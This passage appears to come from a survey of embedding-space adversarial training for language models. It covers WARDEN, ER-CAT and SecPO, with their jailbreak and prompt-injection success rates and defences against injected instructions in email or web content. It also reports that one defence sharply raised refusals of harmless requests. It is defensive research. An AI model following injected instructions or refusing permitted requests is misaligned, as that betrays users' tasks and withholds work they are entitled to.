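CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model fails badly can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the perturbations alone and change this average. Their method, WARDEN, gives example i the weight

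wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/τ),

where Lᵢ is its adversarial loss. If two examples have losses of 0 and 2, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. A limit on the KL divergence between these weights and equal ones keeps the training from concentrating on very few examples. In one version the program recalculates τ for every batch.

This version helped most where the original method left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, it lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in usefulness. With τ fixed at one setting, the rate was 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting. On the same model, this version lowered CAT's rate from 10% to about 5.8%.

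Some of the improvement came with more refusals. With CAPO on Zephyr, the attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The tests also did not include PAIR and the other rewording attacks that had exposed CAT's main weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving hard training examples extra weight does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

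### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) looked for a mathematical reason why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes to the input itself. They studied a linear transformer, which is a simplified network, and gave it prompts containing N solved examples of a regression problem and one unsolved example. The model must infer the rule from the solved examples and apply it to the unsolved one.

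In training, an adversary moves the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker instead changes the last M solved examples themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for adding a harmful suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the model's error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. With σₘᵢₙ = 1 and the other values held fixed, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves this expression.

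The result explains how protection can pass from embeddings to inputs when both are continuous. A linear embedding turns an input change of length ρ into an embedding change no longer than ρ times the largest singular value, so training on a wide enough region covers it. But real tokens are discrete, and the theorem doesn't cover jumps from one token to another. The bound is only an upper limit, and the proof applies to a simpler substitute for the training loss. The result helps explain CAT's success but doesn't show which jailbreaks a given ε will stop.

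The formula also suggests that very large and very small singular values are harmful. Fu and Wang therefore extended CAT with a penalty on the variance of the singular values and called the result ER-CAT. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's, after correcting for answer length.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Preferred answers |
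|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | CAT | 12.6% | 7.8% | 36.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | ER-CAT | 16.4% | 16.0% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 23.6% | 13.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | ER-CAT | 15.6% | 4.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 3.4% | 5.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ER-CAT | 2.4% | 3.8% | 29.7% |

ER-CAT improved the trade-off between protection and usefulness on Llama 2. It made Vicuna more useful but somewhat less protected, and made Llama 3.1 much less useful for a small gain in protection. The penalty may not have caused these differences, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients.

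### Prompt injection: a negative result

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may encounter an attacker's instructions, which it should ignore while carrying out the user's task. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tested whether embedding perturbations could teach Llama 3.1 8B to do this. They trained the model to prefer an answer to the user's instruction over an answer to the injected one. The baseline used injections from a fixed text template. The continuous versions added ten vectors to each injection, initialised them with the embeddings of common words such as "the", and optimised them to make the model follow the injected instruction.

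Chen and colleagues tried three positions for the vectors and two step counts. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Training attack | Steps | Injection success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
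| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six versions blocked most injections, but none did better than fixed text. More steps gave more protection in each position but made the model worse at ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues used text attacks in the rest of their work, partly because deployed attackers "supply text rather than arbitrary embeddings". Miyato and colleagues had made nearly the same observation in 2016.

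The test used fixed text injections, which favours the model trained on them. The baseline looked secure on this test, but when attackers could adapt their wording, three attacks succeeded against it on 84.6% to 95.1% of the test cases. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the six continuous versions, so the table doesn't show how those versions would compare with the baseline under such attacks.

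Several differences could explain why embedding perturbations helped more against jailbreaks:

- **The correct answer.** CAT can teach one refusal for every harmful request. A model facing an injection still has to complete the user's task, so a general habit of refusing is no use to it.
- **What makes the input dangerous.** A jailbreak contains a harmful request, and its embeddings may reveal this. An injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as a request for an anagram, and is wrong only because it comes from an untrusted source.
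- **The alternative.** Template injections are cheap and were already enough to pass the fixed test. Cheap rewritten text left most jailbreak requests open to at least one attack, so perturbations had more to add.
- **The perturbation.** CAT moves the embeddings of the request, while Chen and colleagues added new vectors and left the injected text as it was. Their small step size also meant that ten steps moved each coordinate by only about 0.005.

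The experiments cover one model and one training loss, so they do not separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues argue that this loss limits security because it keeps the model close to its undefended version.

The successful method changed the loss and had a language model rewrite each injection, keeping the best of 240 attempts. The three adaptive attacks then succeeded in only 7.0% to 12.3% of cases. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, and the resulting injections could be reused for other models. The original case for embedding perturbations rested on the computation needed to find strong text attacks during training. Parallel queries to a language model have weakened that case by making the search practical without GCG.

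### From defence back to regularisation

Miyato and colleagues had used perturbations to raise accuracy on clean text, whereas CAT uses them to help a model withstand attacks. It perturbs only the harmful requests, about one in eight of its training examples, and leaves ordinary conversations unchanged. This training usually makes the model less useful. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, CAT lowered Zephyr's score from 7.28 to 5.51. In experiments with CAPO on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger perturbations gave more protection but less utility, the same trade-off seen with adversarial training in image recognition.

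*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) continued the older use in a simpler form. It added random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. Because it doesn't search for the worst direction, the method is closer to R3F than to FreeLB. R3F had performed as well as worst-case perturbations on RoBERTa.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Llama 2 7B scored 29.79% when tuned on the Alpaca instruction set without noise and 64.69% when tuned with it. The gains were 8% to 10% on three newer instruction sets. Llama 2 Chat, which had already been trained further on human preferences, also improved.

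The gain on Alpaca is far larger than any embedding perturbations had produced in classifiers, but the two measures are hard to compare. Classifiers are scored on whether their answers are right, while a judge's preference can also depend on style and length. The length correction that Fu and Wang used in their AlpacaEval tests exists for this reason. Jain and colleagues saw the largest improvement on the instruction set where ordinary tuning had done poorly, as one would expect if the noise works as a regulariser.
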